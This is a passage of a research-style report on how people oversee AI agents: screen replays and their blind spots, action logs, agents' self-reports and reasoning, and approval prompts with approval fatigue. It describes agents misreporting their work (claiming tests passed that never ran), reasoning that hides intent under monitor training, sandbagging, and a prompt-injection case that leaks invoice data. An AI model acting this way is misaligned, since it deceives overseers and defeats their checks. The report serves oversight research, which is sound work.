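Google's "auto browse" feature works in a visible Chrome tab. 9to5Google (2026) reported in January that the tab glows and a side panel lists each step, while the user can visit other sites. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user reviews a plan first and can press "Take over task" at any time. Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" and holds users responsible for the agent's mistakes. Yet users can divide their attention in ways that a railroad employee directing a train could not, since the browser can run more than one task at a time and Google's most expensive plan allows 200 a day.

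OpenAI's ChatGPT Work has a browser that runs on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, progress appears in the conversation and the task continues after the user closes the laptop. The browser pauses for sign-ins and for consequential steps such as payments, and the user can ask for a link to take control of it. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the reviewer sometimes could not take over because the interface had frozen.

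An earlier OpenAI product, since retired, came closer to the drone rule. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise the agent on certain websites. OpenAI's instructions for the cloud browser describe confirmations before particular actions but don't mention a similar requirement to watch. Its *Computer Use* even describes an optional mode in which the Codex agent operates desktop applications after the Mac has locked.

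Anthropic's Cowork agent also gained the ability to work in background windows in September, as Android Authority (2026) reported, and now does so by default on recent Macs. Claude Code keeps more in view. It hides applications the user has not approved, but it leaves its own text window visible and displays a notice that pressing Esc will stop it.

Products for organizations focus more on replay. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio describes a series of screenshots alongside each action's type, coordinates and time. AWS's *Session Recording and Replay* describes a live video of the browser, with a control for taking over, and a recording that also includes error messages, network requests and changes to the page's structure. In a product announcement, Microsoft promises that its replay and action logs show "exactly what the agent saw and did". A replay can come close to showing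 what an agent saw if the agent works from screenshots, but its actions are much harder to capture in pictures.

### What falls between two screenshots

Suppose a warning stays on the screen for two seconds and the recorder takes a picture every five. If the warning appears in the first three seconds after a picture, it will be gone before the next one. If it appears in the last two, the next picture will include it. A warning that is equally likely to appear at any moment therefore has a 2 in 5 chance of being in the recording. In general, for something visible for *d* seconds and a picture every *T* seconds:

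*chance of capture = d ÷ T, if d is less than T*

The recorder is guaranteed to capture the warning only if it takes a screenshot at least every two seconds. A warning that appears three times at unrelated moments has a 78% chance of being captured at least once (1 − 0.6³), compared with 40% for a single appearance.

The formula assumes that the timing of the warning is independent of the timing of the screenshots. This is often untrue when an agent takes its own screenshots, because it acts, waits and then takes one, and many warnings are responses to the action. If a warning appears half a second after each click and lasts for two seconds, a screenshot taken one second after the click will always show it, but one taken three seconds after will always miss it, however many runs the overseer reviews.

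Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) built 149 desktop tasks around this problem for *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments*. In one, a "Cache Error" prompt appears between two screenshots. An agent that relies on screenshots misses the prompt and keeps clicking "Login". An agent that receives a video of the screen sees the prompt, clicks "Refresh" and completes the task. A reviewer with only the first agent's screenshots would see it repeatedly clicking the same button for no apparent reason.

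To keep the video manageable, Liu and colleagues group similar frames, have a model score one frame from each group for relevance, and group the frames more finely if none scores well enough. A replay tool could use the same technique to pick out brief events for a person.

A screenshot can also be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) distinguishes this from failures in which the agent misses a change or responds too late. For example, the shop's order list might refresh just before the agent clicks, and a new order might push every row down by one. The log would have the intended coordinates and the last screenshot would show the right customer at that position, but the refund would go to someone else.

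Continuous video captures what happens between screenshots, but reviewers can still miss brief events if they play it quickly. Browserbase, which hosts browsers for agents, lets reviewers play recordings at up to four times normal speed. At that speed, a two-second warning is on screen for half a second.

### What no screen recording shows

Some of an agent's work never appears on the screen, so a faster camera would not help.

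- The browser sends requests in the background, such as the instruction to email 200 customers after the agent clicks "Publish".
- Other tabs and windows may be open behind the one in the picture. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes a related fault in the desktop agent UI-TARS-desktop, where the screenshot shows the target but not which window will receive the click, and the click lands in the wrong one.
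- Much of a long page lies "below the fold", outside the visible area. Anthropic's browser toolset can give the model a text outline that includes these parts, so an agent may act on a condition that nobody watching had a chance to read.
- A web page can contain text that people cannot see, for example in white letters on a white background. Google warns that attackers may hide instructions this way to make an agent misbehave.
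- Commands in a terminal and requests to an API, including all of the shop's refunds, usually change nothing in the browser window.

The last gap is likely to grow, because developers prefer routes that bypass the screen. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* explains that Claude first tries a direct connection to a service such as Gmail, then a browser, and controls the screen only if neither works. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a proposed standard that lets websites offer functions directly to an agent, including some that the visible page may lack. ChatGPT lists its use of these functions in the conversation, so the overseer must again rely on reading a log.

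A picture can also show success when the task failed. The study of interface failures cites a web agent that reported saving a file it had not written. The overseer can discover this only by looking for the file.

### Finding the right moment in a replay

The time needed to watch a recording depends on how long the run lasted, while the time needed to read a log depends on how much the agent did. For a 40-minute run with 120 logged actions, watching the recording at four times normal speed takes ten minutes, and so does reading the log at five seconds per entry. If slow websites stretch the same work to four hours, watching the recording at that speed takes an hour, but reading the log still takes ten minutes.

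Five seconds per entry is probably optimistic. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) reports that two researchers spent about 20 hours labeling the logs of 96 web runs, which averaged 12 steps each. At that pace, about a minute per step, 120 entries would take two hours. Labeling for research is more careful than an ordinary check, but these logs also contained long page descriptions. Only 25% of the steps mattered for verifying the answer. The rest were mostly page loads, scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

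A good replay therefore has to let the reviewer skip parts of the recording. AWS indexes its recordings by page and by action, so the shop's owner could jump to when the agent opened the price list. Playback by action also skips the waiting between clicks. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each of 53 screenshots, the median in *RecreationWorld*, would finish in under five minutes.

Comparing the state before and after an action can make watching it unnecessary. Two screenshots of the price page would reveal a change in any visible row, and two exports of the whole table would reveal a change in any row at all. The second state must be captured after the agent's last edit, and a replay may not include it. In *RecreationWorld*, every model restarted and inspected its application after the final code change in fewer than half of its runs. The last picture of the application may therefore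 show an earlier version than the one the agent delivered.

Zhang and colleagues' system, HANSEL, selects the pages the agent relied on and reopens them with the agent's filters and search terms still in place. If the agent looked for apartments in the wrong city, the user can correct the location on that page and see the right results. On tasks they completed correctly, the 14 people who tried HANSEL finished faster and reported less effort. But HANSEL uses a language model to choose the pages, and in a separate test it missed about 14% of those that human readers had marked as evidence. An overseer who looks only at its selection could therefore miss an important page.

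There is some evidence that visual displays help people understand a run. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people with experience of coding agents answered questions about ten recorded sessions, shown either as a visual trace or as the tool's ordinary text output. They understood the runs and found errors faster and more accurately with the visual version. Three other projects made similar comparisons. *AgentGUI* (2026) timed eight people using two displays of the same information, *AgentStepper* (2026) compared an interactive debugger with raw logs, and *Atlas* (2026) compared a chat window with and without a visual display.

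All of these interfaces rearrange the record of a coding or research run. None of the comparisons tests a screen recording against an action log of the same run, and no other published study appears to have done so. It is therefore unknown whether people catch more of an agent's errors by watching a replay than by reading its log.

### Privacy

A log can record a refund with an order number and an amount, while a screenshot of the order page may also include the customer's name, address and phone number, along with any message that popped up. Anthropic warns that Claude can see whatever is visible in the applications it uses, including other people's private information.

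If the model runs on a company's servers, the screenshots have to leave the user's computer. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context* raised this objection to a feature that sends desktop screenshots to OpenAI for processing. That feature was designed to give the agent background knowledge, not for oversight, but a replay built from the model's screenshots involves the same transfer.

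One response is to leave sensitive material out of the images. OpenAI's retired agent took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, which kept passwords out of the record. This does little to weaken supervision, since the user knows what they typed. Redaction, or masking parts of an image, is riskier because software that blacks out names and account numbers may also black out the detail that would have shown a refund going to the wrong person.

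Another response is to delete recordings quickly. Copilot Studio keeps its detailed logs for seven days by default, though an administrator can keep them forever or store them without screenshots. Microsoft notes that the agent's ordinary transcripts still contain screenshots even with that last setting. Seven days may be too short, since a customer who checks a bank statement at the end of the month could report a missing refund well after the replay has been deleted.

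Organizations can also keep recordings in storage they control. AWS saves them to a location the customer chooses, and Browserbase lets customers download videos before they expire. This limits who can watch the replay later, but a remote model would still receive the screenshots. For the shop, a reasonable compromise would be to delete the images after a few weeks and keep the text log, with its order numbers and amounts, for as long as customers can dispute a charge.

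## The agent's own plans, reasoning and reports

An agent also writes about its own work. It may write a plan before it starts, reason in writing between tool calls, and send a self-report when it finishes. A shop owner who would never open a log with hundreds of entries will read the self-report, and may read only that, when it is as short as "I updated the Norway price and refunded everyone who overpaid".

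The model writes an agent's reports from whatever is in its context at the time, whereas log entries come from the harness. That context can include old checklists and summaries of earlier attempts as well as the results of tool calls, so the model can describe a refund that it never requested. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that resumed a task with a written account of earlier progress in its context. The agent checked off the remaining steps and declared the task complete without modifying anything.

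### Legibility and faithfulness

Legibility is how easily a reader can understand a text, and faithfulness is how well the text matches what the agent did and why. A text can have one without the other. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to identify the "masked man on the white horse", but told it not to think about the question in its written reasoning. The model wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, then answered correctly. Its written reasoning was legible but showed nothing about how it found the answer.

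The system card also contains an example of the opposite. Researchers told the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol to alternate capital and small letters in its reasoning about a physics question. The model wrote a few phrases about how to comply, but its only work on the question was "20×ln(3)÷ln(3÷2)≈54.2→(A)". The calculation is probably faithful, since it solves the problem, but a reader who doesn't already know the physics can't follow it.

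An overseer can compare an agent's text with the log or the finished work to check whether it matches what the agent did. There is no comparable record of why the agent did it, so researchers have to test the stated reasons indirectly, by experiment.

### What self-reports leave out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares what agents wrote with what they did in 5,851 coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection that developers recorded while working on their own projects, mostly with Claude Code. A language model split the final reports into 20,641 claims. About 63% described actions, 32% outcomes such as "the bug is fixed", and the rest what the agent had not done. The researchers then matched claims to log entries, using fixed rules where a claim named a file or command and the language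 model for most of the others.

Their main measure is omission:

*omission = 1 − (logged actions that at least one claim refers to ÷ all logged actions)*

The median session had 59 actions, and the median omission was 0.949, which is the omission of a report that refers to three of 59 actions (1 − 3/59). The two medians need not come from the same session. The mean omission across 5,115 sessions was 0.906, so on average a report referred to about one in eleven of the session's actions.

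This omission rate mostly reflects how short the reports are. The method links each claim to at most one action, so "I refunded all 60 customers" would count as reporting only one refund. The median report made four claims, and even if each matched a different action in a 59-action session, the omission rate would still be 0.932. Many actions also don't need to be reported, such as opening a file that turned out to be irrelevant.

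The omission rate hardly varied with how the session turned out. It was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed code the agent had written. An overseer therefore can't treat an incomplete report as a sign that the work went badly.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured recoverability, which is how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report alone. A model read each report and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. The researchers compared each list with the log and found a mean F1 of 0.202, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong and missing actions. Short reports also explain much of this low score, because a reader who correctly lists four actions out of 59 gets an F1 of only 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59) = 0.13.

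### Reports that drift towards the plan

Agents often abandon part of what they planned. In the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan and a log, they skipped an average of 28% of the planned steps. Developers were no more likely to change the agent's code after a session that departed from its plan than after one that followed it, which makes sense if agents often improve on a plan after reading more of the code.

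But these departures did affect the reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculated the share of a report's actions that appears in the same order in the plan, and subtracted the share that appears in the log. A positive result means the report resembles the plan more than the work. Suppose the shop's agent plans to read the price list, edit the price table, run the tests and send the refunds, but skips the tests. If its report lists all four steps, the whole report matches the plan and three-quarters of it matches the log, so the result is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

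The median across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports did not generally lean towards the plan. They leaned towards it more when the agent had departed further from it (rank correlation 0.55). In the sessions with the largest departures, the typical report resembled the abandoned plan more than the log.

Part of that correlation comes from how the measure is calculated. If the log contains every planned step in order, any part of the report that matches the plan must also match the log, so the result cannot be positive. The measure also ignores outcomes, so a report that correctly describes the finished work could still score badly. The drift is still a practical problem for developers who treat the plan as a proxy for the work, because a report that repeats the plan will look like confirmation.

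### Claims with nothing behind them

One agent in the study reported "All tests pass" but had never run a test. Its log contained only file reads and text searches through the test files. Another reported that it had created pull request 117, a proposal to merge changes into a project, but it had only inspected the results of an automated check and read some files.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion about how common such claims are, because their method for judging them failed. When a person judged 99 of the claims without seeing the model's verdicts, the two agreed on 56%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. The model accepted 67% of the claims, compared with 36% for the person. The model's leniency is less of a problem for the omission figure, because extra matches could only make that figure too low. The study also covers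 only coding, and the model that read the reports belongs to the same family as most of the agents that wrote them.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) manually checked 435 reports from the same SWE-chat collection. They found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. They also classified 339 claims that agents had conceded were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them, and found that 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

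In many of these cases the agent had done real work. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had covered the previous version. Users needed a median of three further turns to deal with a disputed claim.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions for moments when developers objected to something an agent had done. The sessions include much of SWE-chat, so the two studies are not independent. Agents reported inaccurately on their own work in 22.6% of the 16,118 episodes found. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, although episodes became rarer overall. A shift towards command-line agents, where inaccurate self-reporting is more common, may explain part of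 the growth. The increase was not statistically significant in command-line sessions alone or in code-editor sessions alone.

Admissions of failure appear to be much more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In a test of desktop agents, the agents claimed success at the end of 64 of 71 failed runs. An overseer with limited time should spend it on the reports that claim success.

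### How much of the reasoning users see

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Companies differ in how much of it they reveal. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI provides only summaries, while Anthropic can return the original text to developers. Google shows the full reasoning in its own console but sends other programs only a cryptographic signature.

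The record of a run may contain even less of the agent's reasoning. Only 11.5% of the SWE-chat sessions contained any separate reasoning, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that it was a summary.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that summaries can remove the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a reader needs to judge how confident a model was, and can make its reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not test either claim, because their experiments used only unsummarized reasoning.

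### Whether reasoning reveals what drove an action

In early tests, researchers planted a hint in a question, such as a note that an expert favored answer B, and checked whether a model that followed the hint mentioned it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), this work began with Turpin and others in 2023, and in tests that Chen and others published in 2025, reasoning models mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. More recently, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints, as well as actions that a reader could not have predicted from the reasoning.

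These results show that a model's reasoning can leave out a cause of its actions, but they don't show that the reasoning has no influence on those actions. To test for this influence, researchers have given agents the wrong reasoning and watched how they act. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), a file was locked in one version of a task and unlocked in the other. Given reasoning written for the unlocked version, the small model Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs.

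*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) inserted the reasoning behind one decision into the prompt for another. When about 90% of that reasoning was included, the model's preferred action matched the inserted reasoning in 69% of cases, compared with 98.5% when the prompt and reasoning came from the same decision. Written reasoning therefore strongly influences actions but does not fully determine them.

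*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) found that poker-playing agents almost always made the move they had announced, with mismatches of 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. But the announced move did not always follow from the agent's stated reasons. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42%, when it needed only 16.7% to justify staying in. It restated a rule under which it should raise, but then chose only to call.

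Such departures made up a third of Haiku's classifiable errors but only 8% of DeepSeek's. Almost all of Haiku's were on the cautious side, and telling the model to apply the rule mechanically halved them. Wang also shows that researchers can easily overestimate the problem. When a program guessed the announced move from free text, the apparent mismatch rose to 22–26% for the two models whose text it could parse, because the program often picked up moves that the agent had considered and rejected.

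Models also differ in what they disclose when they depart from instructions. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined how three older models handled source documents they were supposed to represent faithfully. In its reasoning, Claude Sonnet most often argued openly that the source was misinformation before departing from it. GPT-4o typically departed from the source without mentioning it. DeepSeek-V3's reasoning was faithful in 81% of cases. An overseer reading the reasoning would have a chance of noticing Claude's decision but not GPT-4o's.

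The review *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes research in which models relied more on their written reasoning when a problem required more computation and when developers had trained them specifically to reason. Larger models without that training tended to bypass their written reasoning.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much individual reasoning steps influenced the answers of small models solving math problems. They cut the reasoning off after each step and had the model finish it 50 times. They counted a step as important if it changed how often the model reached its original answer. On easier problems, responses were more likely to contain no important steps, because the model was already likely to reach its answer.

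A reader may not recognize a step that matters. In one response, the model suspected an error in its setup at two steps that looked almost identical. One had no effect, while the other raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that tried to pick out the important steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but far worse than the data would have allowed.

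The reasoning of newer models may reveal less about their behavior. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mainly because Astra writes less and sometimes almost nothing. The difference mostly disappeared when both models wrote more, but it persisted in some tests. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers while its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification.

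Astra is also much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at shaping its reasoning on request. When users told the models to follow a rule, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of reasoning passages between 750 and 1,250 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's ability grew during reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, although OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalize the reasoning itself. This ability makes innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence that Astra is behaving well, though it does not show that Astra disguises its reasoning in ordinary use.

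### The case for reading it anyway

Reasoning takes little extra effort to collect, since the model produces it anyway, and most of it is in ordinary language. It can also be the only sign of intent. Suppose the shop's agent refunds a customer €30 instead of €3. The log entry is the same whether the agent misplaced a decimal point, decided that the customer deserved compensation or obeyed an instruction hidden in a web page. The owner needs to respond differently in each case, and reading the reasoning may be the quickest way to tell them apart.

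According to OpenAI, a model that deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities may take the same actions as one that cannot do any better. In OpenAI's evaluations, automated monitors with access to a model's reasoning did substantially better than those with access only to its actions.

A reader with access to the reasoning may still misjudge it. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models a program, another model's security analysis of it and a reference answer. All three accepted a claim that embedded null characters would make the program write past the end of its allotted memory. Human reviewers rejected the claim because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. Of 34 incorrect analyses written by three models, the jury correctly labeled only 4.

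Developers could also lose this source of evidence by trying to improve it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes an experiment that used a second model to check an agent's reasoning for signs of cheating. Under too much training pressure, the agent learned to hide its intent and continued to cheat. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, adds that future models might reason in internal numerical states instead of words, leaving an overseer with less to read.

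If an agent writes in its reasoning that it will get around an approval step, the overseer has good reason to stop it. But the reasoning may leave things out, so the overseer still has to check the agent's actions when the reasoning contains nothing suspicious.

### Linking claims to the record

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend displaying the report alongside the plan and the log. An interface could link each claim about an action to the tool call that performed it. A claim about an outcome needs a link to the action that verified it, and the interface could mark any outcome that no action verified. For the shop, the result might look like this:

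| Claim in the self-report | Evidence it needs | What the owner would see |
|---|---|---|
| "I changed the Norway price." | The edit to the price table | A link to the edit |
| "I did not change any other prices." | The complete diff | A link to the diff |
| "All tests pass." | A test run after the last edit | "Not verified": the last test run came before the edit |
| "Every overcharged customer has a refund." | A comparison of orders with completed refunds | "Not verified": the agent never made the comparison |

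A link to a real entry can still mislead. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a code checker, kept only a line stating that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and reported "All clean". The line showed that the check had run, but not whether it had found errors. *Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution* (2026) describes agents that printed a success message without running a relevant test, or wrote tests that would always pass. A useful link therefore has to show what the agent tested, on which version and with what result.

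Yang and colleagues propose that reports include these details and state what remains unchecked. One agent tested a plugin in isolation and assured the user that it would start normally, but the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. A faithful report would have included the result of the isolated test and the fact that nobody had tried the plugin in the full program. Yang and colleagues have not tested whether such reports lead readers to make better decisions.

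Software can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses a language model to compare each claim with the record of the run. It caught 87% of unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught 60% when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. These figures may be too high, because the researchers developed the detector on cases from SWE-chat and tested it on other reports from the same collection, which they had annotated themselves.

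Simpler checks need no language model. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten claimed fixes in a working system by looking for the named piece of code and the place where the program calls it, and four failed. Ten claims are too few to estimate an error rate, but developers could run this kind of check on every claimed fix.

An agent trained to satisfy these checks can avoid false claims by claiming almost nothing, so Yang and colleagues suggest that evaluators also penalize reports that hedge too much or leave out real progress. They warn that training might teach agents to evade an imperfect detector.

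Linking an agent's claims to its log also can't verify anything the log doesn't record. The claim "I refunded 60 customers" may link only to the command that started the refund script, so the interface would have to check the claim against the payment company's records.

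## People watching and approving actions during a run

On Thursday, the shop's owner can learn from a log, a replay or a self-report that the agent refunded the wrong customers on Wednesday. To prevent those refunds, someone has to notice the problem while the agent is still working.

An overseer can supervise a run live either by watching it continuously or by approving single actions. An overseer who watches steps in if something looks wrong, as a drone pilot does. With approval, the harness stops before an action and waits for the overseer to allow or deny it. Approval should be safer because the agent can't proceed when the overseer stops paying attention, but it works only if people read a request before they allow it.

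### Watching a run as it happens

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested continuous watching on websites with "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users through hidden terms or misleading default choices. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent, mainly because they were cautious and often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. The display put the agent's written plan beside the live screen, as many products do. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly.

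People rarely watch agents closely in ordinary work. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing the result. According to Vaughan (2026), most of these developers "never proactively" examined an agent's reasoning and only glanced at its logs.

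Developers do intervene, though. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. A person can do that without watching the whole run. One regular AI user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

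### What an approval prompt leaves out

A typical approval prompt shows the tool and perhaps its arguments, such as a refund of three euros on order 1048, but not the original charge or the new delivery price.

An approval prompt can also leave out most of what the overseer is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the script contains. The paper analyzed 290 reports about agents working on users' files. Uninformative prompts contributed to the problem in 31 of them, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

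Even an approval prompt that shows every argument may be inadequate if the danger comes from an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A malicious note in one document leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename is unremarkable, so nothing in the prompt shows the user that approving it would break their own rule.

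Hossain and colleagues tested four prompts on 80 volunteers, 20 per prompt. Every volunteer judged 12 proposed actions, half of which violated the user's instructions. The simplest prompt had a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, and the third added the user's original instructions and a full log in time order. The last contained the same facts as the log, but it linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

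| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined effect, linked to events | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organizing it is less certain. After adjustment, the last version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each version.

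Better prompts also take longer to read. At the median times in the table, approving the shop's 60 refunds one by one would take about 16 minutes with short descriptions and 39 minutes with full logs. The volunteers made only 12 decisions each, and because half the actions were unsafe, they had good reason to read carefully. An overseer at work may see hundreds of harmless prompts before a dangerous one.

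### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code.

The 97% approval rate is consistent with careful review. If one prompt in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of prompts. Anthropic says most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

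People's efforts to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence. As of June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules cover programs such as Python, which can run almost any code, so they are nearly as permissive as having no prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

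In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading every request defeats the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". About three-quarters of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests.

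Current products offer few options between constant prompts and little control. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The agents tended either to ask often or to rely on an automated reviewer that users had little ability to inspect or control.

### Anthropic's test with planted commands

Anthropic also measured how often people stop a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

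The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, an automated check that can replace the prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, from which one can work out the remaining counts:

| | Tester denied it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
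| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

As the bottom of the table shows, testers caught few of the commands that the classifier missed, denying only 6 of the 116 it allowed, about 5%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. The programmer Willison pointed out that the classifier still missed 11%.

People's performance also fell during a session. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue. But the vendor didn't explain in the announcement how it chose when to plant each command, so some of the decline could reflect differences between the people who reached 50 prompts and those who didn't.

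A larger gap in the comparison is that it covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's announcement gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier. The setting may also have affected the testers. People have less to lose in a test environment than in their own code, but they might be more careful if they know they are being evaluated.

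Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default, instead of asking about each action, in new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans from August 14. The company has a commercial interest in the change because agents can work longer without interruption, and it reported that business customers who use the classifier complete more work. An independent replication that reports false-alarm rates would be valuable. Even allowing for these problems, the testers' 13.6% is too low for a person clicking through prompts to count as a dependable safeguard.

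Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode, and another model graded the harm. If the safety system flagged more trivial cases in one mode, the percentages would differ even if serious harm were equally common in both. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

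### Why attention fails

Psychologists studied these problems long before AI agents existed. In 1948 Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by wartime radar operators who missed signals. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps and reported the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. Their accuracy fell by roughly 10% to 15% within half an hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

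Research on vigilance applies most directly to continuous watching, where almost everything on the screen is normal and the watcher has nothing to do. Someone approving actions has to respond every few seconds, so their problem is closer to habituation, in which people notice a repeated warning less and less. Salerno and colleagues draw the same comparison with research on security warnings.

Automation complacency is a failure to check a system that usually works. In an experiment that Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published in 1993, participants carried out two flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They also had to catch any faults the system missed. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they detected about 33% of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they detected about 82%. The problem did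 not appear when participants had only the gauges to watch.

That last result supports the railroad rule against unrelated tasks. A developer who approves commands while writing other code is in much the same position as the participants with two other jobs. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees described becoming complacent, examining an AI system's work at first but stopping after deciding that it was doing a good job. Another became careful again only after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

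The third mechanism is loss of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what it means. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this by having people make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an automated adviser. When the adviser failed, people who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide on their own. An owner who looks up from other work to find a refund prompt has the same difficulty. By then the agent may have read a dozen pages and discarded two approaches, but the prompt describes only the next step.

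### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage builds up over months and years as well as within a session. They begin with an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared for the rare cases in which it needs them. Applied to agents, the argument has four steps:

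1. To judge an agent's action, an overseer needs knowledge of the subject, critical thinking and an understanding of the run so far.
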